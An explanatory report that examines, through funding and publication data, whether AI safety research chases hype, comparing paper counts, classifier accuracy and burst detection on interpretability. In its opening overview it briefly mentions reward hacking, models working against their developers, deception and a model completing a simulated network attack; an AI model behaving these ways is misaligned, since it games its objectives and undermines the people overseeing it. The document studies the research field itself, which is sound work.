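# Does AI safety research follow hype? What publication data can and cannot show

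## What would it mean for AI safety research to follow hype?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that machines could threaten human survival if they became far more capable than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

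Other scholars define AI safety much more broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a topic closer to ordinary reliability engineering than to human extinction. Two counts of "AI safety papers" can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

Researchers divide the field into agendas, lines of work that share an aim or a method. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Alignment training pushes a model's behaviour toward what its developers intend, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot easily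 check. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or for tendencies such as deception. Researchers in robustness and red-teaming attack a model to find the inputs that break its safeguards, then try to build better safeguards. Agent foundations, the most theoretical agenda, is the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are. Governance research covers the laws, standards and institutions that apply to AI.

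### Who pays, and where the work appears

Much of the money has come from philanthropy. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The field's biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it adds up all the published grants from two of the foundation's funds. The next largest funders it lists for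 that year are Longview Philanthropy at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million. Some of the bulletin's totals overlap because funders also give money to one another.

Governments, companies and investors also fund safety research, sometimes together. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which made its first grants in February 2026 to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts the fund at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several foundations and public bodies in Canada and Australia among the other backers. A paper supported by such a fund has no single type of funder. Investors have put about $268 million of venture capital into safety startups, according to *A Genealogy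 of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post based on a table of 323 documented events in the field's history. AI companies' spending on their own safety staff is harder to find because grants databases do not include salaries.

The work appears in an equally mixed set of places. Some of it goes to the large machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and some to journals. A great deal goes to arXiv, a repository where authors post papers before peer review or without it. AI companies publish on their own sites, and many researchers post on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts this down largely to speed: even the fastest conferences take about three months, which researchers at the frontier consider very slow. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

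Any count of papers misses whatever its sources leave out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work and added influential arXiv papers by following citations, but left out the forums. Company research has a different gap. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. So a topic can be missing from the public record because nobody worked on it or because an employer discouraged researchers from publishing on it.

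### Two charges

People who complain that safety research follows hype often conflate two claims. The first is that researchers choose topics for the money or attention they bring, beyond what the importance and tractability of the problem would justify. The second is that researchers increase their paper or citation counts without producing more knowledge.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, has drawn the most open accusations that researchers choose topics because of hype. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wryly listed students' need for advisors, funders' need for grant recipients, and free pizza as reasons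 academics had joined in.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a widely read forum post, makes a version of the charge that doesn't assume researchers are cynical. It imagines two newcomers. One picks a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. The other picks an easier problem and soon has something to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield visible progress, whether or not those problems matter. The post calls this streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. It assumes that streetlighting is common and argues mainly about the causes. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what it condemns is correct prioritisation by tractability. Tractability is a good reason to choose a topic, unless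 the tractable problem has little to do with the harm that the field exists to prevent.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, publicly objected to a researcher's claim to have published 113 AI papers in one year. Farid said he could not carefully read 100 technical papers in that time, let alone help write them, Futurism reported. The dispute was about AI research in general, and it doesn't show why anyone picked a topic.

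Following fashion or funding is a separate charge from inflating paper and citation counts, and a researcher can do either without the other. Two invented researchers illustrate this. Ana gives up a problem she considers crucial because a foundation has announced grants for a fashionable one. She spends three years on the new topic, writes two careful papers and cites only what she used. Ben has worked on the same unfashionable problem since 2015 and believes in it. His university promotes people by counting papers, so he splits one result into five papers and asks his former students to cite all five.

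In publication data, padding can look like a change of topic. Suppose ten teams work on each of two topics, and every team finishes one study a year and publishes it as one paper. If the teams on one topic start splitting every study into three papers, they publish 30 papers a year to the other topic's ten. Their topic's share of papers rises from 50% to 75%, although no team has switched topics.

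### Papers, citations and Goodhart's law

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, mostly uses the raw number of papers to measure output and the raw number of citations (references from later papers) to measure use. However, researchers also cite work to criticise it or out of politeness.

The h-index combines an author's paper and citation counts into one number. It is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 40, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. A thousand more citations to the first paper would not change it, but one more to the fourth paper and four more to the fifth would raise it to 5.

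The impact factor is a similar measure for journals. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations made that year to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years. With 300 citations and 100 articles, the impact factor is 3. Because it is an average, a few heavily cited articles can make it high even if most are rarely cited. It is also of little use for a field that publishes so much on arXiv and on forums.

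Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. When nobody rewards paper counts, people usually produce more papers by doing more research, so the count tracks research fairly well. Once jobs and grants depend on the count, people look for easier ways to raise it, and it tracks research less closely. Citation counts have the same problem, since getting five citations from friendly colleagues is easier than writing a good paper.

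Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models, invite the same problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes an industry researcher who described how someone invents an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then "everyone will align around those numbers." The same study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about how much various barriers had kept them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, effects on publication averaged 1.0, against 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. These results give some reason not to assume that publication pressure explains everything, but they are only indirect evidence on how people choose topics, because the question was about one kind of method.

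### What it would take to show that topics follow hype

The charge that research topics follow hype is a claim about causes, so a rising number of papers cannot establish it. To test it, an investigator would need yearly figures for each topic's papers, funding, attention and importance. The figures for attention have to come from outside the papers, for example from press coverage or web searches. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses arXiv counts as its proxy for attention, which is reasonable for its own purpose, but using them in this test would mean comparing paper counts with themselves. Importance is how much harm a solution would prevent, and the nearest thing to data on it is experts' rankings.

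With these in hand, one can state the charge as a calculation:

excess share = a topic's actual share of papers − the share that its importance and tractability would justify

If a topic accounts for 30% of papers but merits 20%, its excess is ten percentage points. Research follows hype to the extent that the excess is largest in topics that had already received more money or attention than their importance warranted, and nothing else explains the pattern. The money or attention has to come first, because funders can also move into topics that already have many papers.

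The test fails without the importance series, which is the one people are most tempted to skip. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work on a list of areas the foundation had drawn up with its technical advisers, and invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about them." Such a call is meant to get researchers to change topic because of money. Whether those who do so have followed hype depends on whether the list was good, and papers and grants would look the same either way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Almost Nobody Is Funded to Figure Out What Work Would Solve*, one participant complained that the field chooses what to research without much careful thought because nobody pays for that thinking.

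A surge can also have innocent causes, most obviously that a problem has become more urgent. Coefficient Giving says it has accelerated partly because capabilities are progressing rapidly, AI agents that write code are on the rise, and experts now expect transformative AI sooner. If that is right, money, attention and papers should all rise, and it would be alarming if they did not. The foundation also expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use it, which has less to do with the problems themselves.

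A new kind of model can also let researchers study a problem they couldn't study before. For example, they couldn't red-team a widely used chatbot until one existed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, and links the shift to the deployment of chat models. If a new model is the cause, work should increase soon after its release, both in groups with new grants and in groups without them.

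Cost also favors computational papers. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of human-AI interaction, estimated at $300,000, after losing a grant. With such a difference in cost, a field will fill up with computational papers even if its researchers ignore fashion. This reasonably explains a surge, but streetlighting remains a concern because the questions that are cheaper to study may still be less important.

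Finally, the whole field may simply be growing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh saw publications increase from 2016 on and assumed that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible. This growth raises the number of papers on most topics at once, so the calculation above uses each topic's share of papers.

These causes are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought money and attention to AI safety, and it also made several problems more pressing and easier to study. Events that changed only one of the causes would provide better evidence. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that same month may be one such event, because it also ended the exchange's charitable fund. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $18.7 million given by the fund to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022. The collapse didn't make any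 safety problem less important, so if work on the topics the fund had supported then fell behind comparable work elsewhere, the loss of money was probably the reason.

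## How much AI safety research is there, and what is it about?

No journal or repository category gathers all AI safety papers, so anyone counting them must choose a rule for recognising them and a collection of papers to apply it to. Depending on those two choices, safety makes up 2% or 12% of recent AI research, and the count over roughly the same years is a couple of hundred papers or tens of thousands.

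The largest count is in *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO counted about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. A dataset released on LessWrong in 2026 covers only three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used a language model to process the title and abstract of every accepted paper. *Whose Safety?* uses a similar method on ten conferences, which are those three, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched conference proceedings for keywords instead.

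Two other collections cover more than conference papers. The LessWrong history of the field that lists 323 events also includes yearly searches of arXiv. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) manually added papers from 35 safety labs and individual researchers to their earlier collection.

| Corpus | Sources | Years | Inclusion rule | Safety papers | Share of AI research |
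|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Five databases of scholarly articles, including arXiv | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on articles that staff had labelled | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Three-conference dataset | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 (without NeurIPS 2026) | Language model reads title and abstract | 2,328 of 55,794 | 4.2% overall; 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Main tracks of ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Language models read title and abstract in two stages | 2,182 of 69,290 | 3.1% overall; 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
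| Chalkidis and Søgaard | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and five language-processing conferences | 2022–2025 | Keywords in title or abstract | Over 2,000 in 2025 | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| arXiv search | arXiv | 2015 to mid-2026 | One combined query of safety phrases | 3,813 in 2025 | No figure |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Earlier collection plus 35 labs and researchers | To July 2025 | Selection by hand | 1,780 | No figure |

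### How each rule works and where it errs

ETO's definition of AI safety research is deliberately broad. *How we define AI safety tools* describes such research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. It includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and even user training, so an article on a credit-scoring model that discriminates would count. It leaves out research agendas, studies of the safety field itself, and most research on policy and privacy. An article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments would not count.

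To apply the definition at scale, ETO's staff first labelled 2,806 articles by reading their titles and abstracts. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same written definition and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them keyword matches, used them to label more articles automatically, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels.

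ETO tested the classifier against the staff's labels. Its precision was 73.1%, meaning about 73 of every 100 articles it accepted were about safety. Its recall was 79.8%, meaning it found about 80 of every 100 safety articles. If those rates held everywhere, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would be about safety and another 8,000 safety articles would be missing, for a true total of about 41,000. The errors would nearly cancel in the total, but about a quarter of the articles counted would still not be about safety.

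But precision also depends on how common safety papers are in the pool being classified. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of safety papers and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else. In a pool of 1,000 papers of which 300 concern safety, it accepts 240 of those and 7 others, a precision of 97%. If only 20 of the 1,000 concern safety, it accepts 16 of those and about 10 others, and precision drops to roughly 62%. ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety was probably more common among them than in AI research at large. But much of the wider literature is easy to reject, which would reduce the share wrongly accepted. Measuring the accuracy of the 45,000 figure would require a labelled random sample of that literature.

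The 2% also depends on what ETO counts as AI research. ETO decides this with another classifier, trained on the subject tags that authors choose when they post to arXiv. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested an earlier version of this classifier and found a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%.

Language models handle context better than keyword searches do. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical images, for example, and a model that reads the abstract can usually distinguish this from the safety meaning. For the three-conference dataset, a model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The dataset includes the model's reasoning for every paper, but no error rate against human labels. The missing error rate matters most for the early years, when there were few safety papers. The dataset has nine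 for 2019, out of 2,701 papers. If the model wrongly labelled just one paper in 500 as safety, about five of those nine would be mistakes. The 25-fold rise in safety's share since 2019 therefore depends on an uncertain starting figure, and the rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is safer to quote.

*Whose Safety?* did more to check its classifications. In the first stage, a model sorted all 69,290 papers and kept 3,172 as safety papers, under instructions to keep any that were doubtful. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, leaving 2,182. The researchers then ran a model from a different family on samples of the same papers. The two models made the same decision to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time in the first stage, but only 85% of the time in the second.

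Even 85% is flattering, because most papers passed the second stage, and two models that nearly always answer yes will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the second stage, the raters agreed on 85% of papers and the score was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance: (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. A related measure that is more reliable when most papers get the same answer was 0.79.

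One of the researchers also judged the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 second-stage disputes but only 12 of 30 first-stage ones. All 18 first-stage errors were papers that the study's model had kept but the researcher would have dropped, and the second stage is meant to remove such papers. These checks can't catch a paper that both models got wrong.

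Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search is the easiest method to repeat and the crudest. They looked for words such as "safe", "harm", "threat", "risk" and "jailbreak", along with terms for narrower topics such as toxicity, fairness and misinformation. "Risk" is also the standard term in learning theory for a model's expected error, so a paper with no connection to harm can match. The list also omits "interpretability", the largest topic in the other conference counts, so the search finds a paper on that topic only if its abstract contains another listed word. Chalkidis and Søgaard made some terms more specific after looking at the results, but had too many matches to check by hand. They say they care more about trends than precise numbers.

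### How a wider search can look like growth

Changes in search method can also distort a trend, as they did in the arXiv searches in the LessWrong history. Its author tracked 23 research directions, at first by searching for exact phrases. Over several rounds, the author added synonyms, searched abstracts as well as titles, and chose a separate set of arXiv categories for each topic, so that the search for adversarial attacks also covered computer security and computer vision. These changes inflated the counts for individual topics, and the author eventually concluded that much of the apparent jump came from the broader searches rather than more research.

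Suppose that 100 papers on a topic appear every year. In 2021 someone searches for one phrase and finds 30 of that year's papers. In 2025 they search for that phrase or any of five synonyms and find 90. The count has tripled, although the number of papers published each year has not changed. Using the wider search for every year removes this error but can leave another. If the added words are common in machine learning generally, the search picks up more unrelated papers each year, and the count partly reflects the growth of machine learning.

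The bare word "interpretability" was the worst search term, because researchers all over machine learning use it, often for work with no connection to safety. The author found that it had pulled in almost all of general machine learning. Dropping it and keeping narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable parts), cut the count severalfold. The remaining count was 69 papers in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. Interpretability research therefore did boom, growing more than ninefold in four years, but the boom was much smaller than the earlier curve showed.

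Adding the topic counts together would also have counted some papers twice, because some topics sit inside others. For example, a paper on steering a model by altering its internal activity would count under both steering and interpretability. The author therefore ran one combined query that counts each paper once. It found 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. These are the best of the arXiv figures, but they still depend on the words researchers choose. The count would rise if people started calling their existing work "AI safety" because the phrase had become respectable.

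### Why the estimates differ so much

Between 2019 and 2023, the three conferences accepted just 215 papers that the language model classed as safety. ETO's total for almost the same years is about 200 times larger. Most of that gap comes from where the two projects looked. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, then ETO's pool contains some 2.25 million AI articles, about 100 times the 22,661 papers that the three conferences accepted. The remaining factor of two is the difference in shares, since ETO classes about 2% of its pool as safety and the conference dataset just under 1%:

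ratio of counts ≈ ratio of pools × ratio of shares ≈ 100 × 2 = 200

The definition of safety can change the count of papers by much more than a factor of two. *Whose Safety?* tested this directly by comparing its labels with those of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which had already classified many papers from the same conferences. *Mind the Gap!* selected papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check whether each one belonged. The two projects shared 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that *Mind the Gap!* classed as safety, *Whose Safety?* classed only 27% as safety in its first stage. It classed 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. *Mind the Gap!* follows an older, broader tradition that treats robustness and uncertainty as safety problems. The two projects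 agreed 81% of the time on ethics papers, so the disagreement is specific to the word "safety".

A broad definition also explains most of the gap between 6% and 12% at the big conferences in 2025. At the seven machine learning and language conferences in *Whose Safety?*, safety made up 6.4% of that year's papers and ethics another 4.2%. The total of 10.6% is close to the 12% that Chalkidis and Søgaard found with keywords that also cover fairness and toxicity. The lists of conferences overlap only in part and the individual papers must differ a good deal, but the totals are consistent with the definition being the main difference.

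The definition also changes how fast the field seems to grow. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share of papers rose by about a third in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, but sixfold in the three-conference dataset, from 1.0% to 6.1%. Fairness, toxicity and factual accuracy were established topics before ChatGPT, so a definition that includes them starts from a high base and shows slower growth.

Even two releases from one project may not be comparable. ETO reported that 30% of its 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, had an American author. Its newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, give the United States 11,829 articles, or 21%. Replacing 2018 with a much busier 2024 should have raised the American total, so the data or the processing has probably changed. The 21% implies a new worldwide total of roughly 56,000, but the difference between the two totals can't be used to measure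 growth.

A fair comparison keeps the source, the rule and the version of the data fixed, and uses safety's share of papers rather than the number of safety papers. In the three-conference dataset, the yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the conferences grew more than fourfold, so safety's share rose only 25-fold. Using shares also lets us include 2026, even though that year's NeurIPS papers are missing, because safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

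The two language-model counts are also close year by year. The three-conference dataset puts safety at 1.5% of papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025, and *Whose Safety?* puts it at 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two projects may well share mistakes. Both sort papers into nearly the same four classes, use nearly the same list of topics, and rely on models from the same developer, DeepSeek.

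There is little doubt that the field has grown, because very different sources agree on it. ETO's count rose 312%, or roughly fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. In *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a commercial index of mostly peer-reviewed work, for publications from 1995 to June 2025 and found that 81.58% had appeared in the last five years. Their set of publications is clearly far smaller than ETO's, since it had 3,971 citations in total, while ETO's average of 28 per article implies more than 1.2 million.

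### What the papers are about

Both language-model counts give every safety paper one main topic, so their breakdowns can stand side by side.

| Main topic | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 | Three-conference dataset, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 34.9% | 28.2% |
| Red-teaming | 19.3% | 12.3% |
| Alignment training | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 5.8% | 12.8% |
| Safeguards | 5.7% | 8.5% |
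| Scalable oversight | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Everything else | 10.9% | 11.5% |

Interpretability is the largest topic in both datasets, and alignment training has almost the same share in each. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25.2% of papers in one count and 25.1% in the other, but *Whose Safety?* has a far larger share of red-teaming and a far smaller share of adversarial robustness. Both labels cover attacks on models, and the two projects evidently draw the line between them in different places. It is safer to merge such closely related topics when comparing datasets. The second model in *Whose Safety?* agreed with the first on a paper's broad topic group 85% of the time (kappa 0.83), so the groups are much more reliable than the judgement of whether a paper belongs in the study.

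The gap of nearly seven points on interpretability is harder to explain by merging labels. Timing may explain part of it. The field has grown so quickly that a breakdown over several years mostly reflects the last one or two. In *Whose Safety?*, 59% of the papers date from 2025, and in the three-conference dataset, 43% date from 2026. Interpretability's share was falling over this period, so the three-conference dataset, which runs a year longer, should contain less of it. The extra conferences in *Whose Safety?* may also have a different mix of topics.

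Interpretability also ranks first partly because of what counts as safety research. *Whose Safety?* includes interpretability work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the models are toys. It excludes robustness research on narrow vision models, which it classes as reliability. The opposite choices are also defensible and might put robustness first. Roughly this happened in *AI Safety for Everyone*, where a broader definition made noise and outliers the largest topic. Interpretability is therefore the largest part of AI safety research among papers at large conferences when the definition centres on highly capable models, but it may not be under other definitions or in other venues.

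The small categories need even more careful interpretation. Governance accounts for about 1% of papers in both breakdowns, but legal scholars and policy analysts are unlikely to publish mainly at NeurIPS. ETO's rule also excludes most policy research, so none of these three counts can show how much governance research exists.

### What all the counts miss

The conference counts omit everything published elsewhere, including preprints that never went to a conference, workshop papers, journal articles, company reports and blog posts. The makers of the three-conference dataset therefore suggest reading their figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. *Whose Safety?* also leaves out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers often publish new tests of AI models there, so the breakdown probably understates how common evaluations are.

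ETO covers preprints and journals, but its safety count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and its coverage of Chinese journals is also incomplete. Counts for the most recent years are always somewhat low because the databases take time to add new publications, which can make growth seem to slow at the end of a series.

Companies describe much of their safety testing in the documents that accompany a new model. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched such documents from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but did so separately, so the 12% doesn't include them. Because that figure is a count of conference papers, it also leaves out government evaluations, even those that bear directly on what AI systems can do. In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step test attack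 on a computer network.

Some researchers are trying to fill these gaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and researchers named in earlier surveys of the field, so their collection covers established groups better than new ones. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database whose creator is working on a way to include LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs.

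Forum posts are hard to count alongside papers because some report months of experiments, others are passing thoughts, and many announce a paper that is already in the count. Anyone who includes them has to decide what makes a post equivalent to a paper, and that decision could change the totals as much as the definition of safety does.

The missing work is spread unevenly across topics. AI control, for example, accounts for two of the 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* and nine of the 2,328 in the three-conference dataset. The conference data can't show whether very few people work on control or whether those who do publish mainly on forums and their organisations' websites.

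## How do statistical methods detect a fad?

A fad is a topic whose share of papers rises quickly and then falls, even though nobody has solved the problem or adopted the method as routine practice. Paper counts can show the rise and fall. The standard tool is burst detection, which finds periods when a topic appears more often than usual.

No published study appears to have run burst detection on AI safety papers. Azmi and colleagues mapped the keywords that occur together in 608 publications, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used yearly totals, a word cloud and a similar map of terms. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, drew growth curves for groups of papers that cite one another, and found that robustness research began growing rapidly around 2017. But a rising curve in a growing field is not necessarily a burst. The arXiv counts in the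 LessWrong history of the field are detailed enough to try burst detection on one agenda, interpretability.

### Kleinberg's algorithm

*Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced a method that is now commonly used to look for research trends. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, devised it to organise his email better and also applied it to the titles of conference papers. The version for paper titles suits yearly counts. It assumes that a topic is always in either a base state or a burst state, and finds the sequence of states that best fits the counts without too many switches.

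The first step is to find the base rate. Let r be the number of papers on the topic in a given year and d the number of all papers that year. Adding these up over every year gives the totals R and D, and the base rate is the topic's overall share:

p₀ = R / D

In the burst state, the expected share is higher by a factor s, the scaling parameter, which the investigator chooses:

p₁ = s × p₀

Each year then gets a cost for each state. If every paper had the same independent chance p of being about the topic, the binomial formula would give the probability of seeing exactly r such papers among d. The cost is the negative logarithm of that probability:

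cost = −ln [ C(d, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʳ ]

Here C(d, r) is the number of ways to pick r papers out of d. The less likely a count is, the higher its cost. Suppose 20 of a year's 100 papers are on a topic whose base rate is 10%, and s is 2. The probability of exactly 20 is about 0.1% in the base state and 9.9% in the burst state, so the costs are 6.7 and 2.3, and the burst state fits that year better.

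Choosing the cheaper state separately for each year would break a long burst into fragments whenever one year happened to be weak. Kleinberg therefore charges for every move from the base state to the burst state:

switching cost = γ × ln n

Here n is the number of years, and γ is a second parameter, often set to 1. Moving back down carries no penalty. With five years of data and γ at 1, the penalty for moving up is ln 5, or about 1.61. Because the penalty is on a logarithmic scale, the algorithm accepts a burst only if the burst state makes the counts more than five times as probable as the base state does.

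The last step is to find the cheapest path through the years. Two states and five years allow 32 paths, few enough to compare by hand, but the number doubles with each added year. The algorithm avoids listing them all by recording, for each year and state, only the cheapest way of getting there:

cheapest total for a state this year = this year's cost in that state + the smaller of the two totals from last year, each including any switching cost

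Every path starts in the base state. After the final year, the algorithm takes the lower of the two totals and traces back the path that produced it. A run of consecutive years in the burst state is a burst, and its weight is how much lower the total for those years is in the burst state than in the base state.

### Trying it on interpretability

Interpretability papers on arXiv increased roughly 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, but this alone does not indicate a burst, because the combined count of safety papers rose about 10.9-fold. Interpretability's share of that count fell from 19.7% to 11.7% and then recovered to 17.2%.

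Over the five years there were 1,189 interpretability papers and 7,672 safety papers, so the base rate is 15.5%. The number of ways to pick the papers is the same in both states and cancels out, which leaves a simple formula for how much cheaper the burst state is in any year:

saving = r × ln s + (d − r) × ln [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

A positive saving favours the burst state.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Share | Saving if s = 2 | Saving if s = 1.2 |
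|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% | −9.3 | +2.0 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% | −14.0 | +1.8 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% | −68.4 | −5.8 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% | −213.7 | −25.4 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% | −184.0 | +1.8 |

With s at 2, the algorithm finds no burst. The burst state would fit a year better than the baseline state only if interpretability's share exceeded 22.6% that year, and no year comes close. Lowering the penalty for switching states therefore wouldn't produce a burst.

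With s at 1.2, the algorithm finds two bursts. The first covers 2021 and 2022. Treating those years as a burst improves the fit by 3.9, well above the penalty of 1.61 for switching into the burst state. The second is 2025, where the improvement is 1.84, barely above the penalty. Raising γ from 1 to 1.2 or s to 1.3 would remove the second burst, and raising s to 1.5 would remove the first as well.

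The stronger burst at this setting falls in the two years with the fewest interpretability papers. This is because the algorithm uses interpretability's share of safety papers, and the early years' shares were above the base rate. That rate is mostly an average of 2024 and 2025, which supply 78% of all the safety papers. With no data before 2021, the calculation can't show whether the early shares were the end of an earlier surge or the normal level at the time.

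A scaling parameter as low as 1.2 is also hard to defend here. The binomial formula assumes that papers are independent, but one team may write five papers on the same idea, and one new tool may prompt fifty papers. Real shares therefore vary more than the formula allows. With thousands of papers a year, even a small variation in share can improve the fit by more than the switching penalty of 1.61.

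The calculation also assumes that every interpretability paper is in the safety corpus, but the two series come from different searches. An interpretability paper that contains none of the phrases in the combined safety search counts toward the interpretability series but not the safety corpus. If such papers became more common, the real trend would differ from the one in the table. For example, if 20% of interpretability papers fell outside the safety corpus in 2021 and 40% did in 2025, interpretability's true share would have dropped from 15.7% to 10.3%.

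*Whose Safety?* avoids this problem by giving each safety paper one main topic. Across the ten conferences it covers, interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, so the starting figure is uncertain, but this corpus shows no lasting rise in interpretability's share either.

The result changes if the comparison is with AI research as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five large AI conferences. It found that 13 of the 12,121 papers accepted in 2023 were on mechanistic interpretability, as were 27 of 14,399 in 2024 and 100 of 19,800 in 2025. Running Kleinberg's algorithm on these three years with s set to 2 puts 2025 in a burst that saves 9.5, against a switching cost of 1.1. Mechanistic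 interpretability has therefore surged within AI research, although interpretability has not clearly surged within AI safety. The claim that interpretability crowds out other safety agendas depends on the comparison within AI safety, which gives it little support. Critics could still be right that interpretability's share is too large, because burst detection compares a topic with its own average and not with the share it deserves.

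### Settings and vocabulary

Many researchers leave the two parameters at their usual values. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020), for example, set the scaling parameter s to 2 and γ to 1 for both research funding and publications. But the right values depend on the length of the series. When Kleinberg analysed two centuries of US presidents' State of the Union addresses, small values of s often produced bursts lasting several decades. Values of 8 or 16 were better at picking out events that lasted five to ten years.

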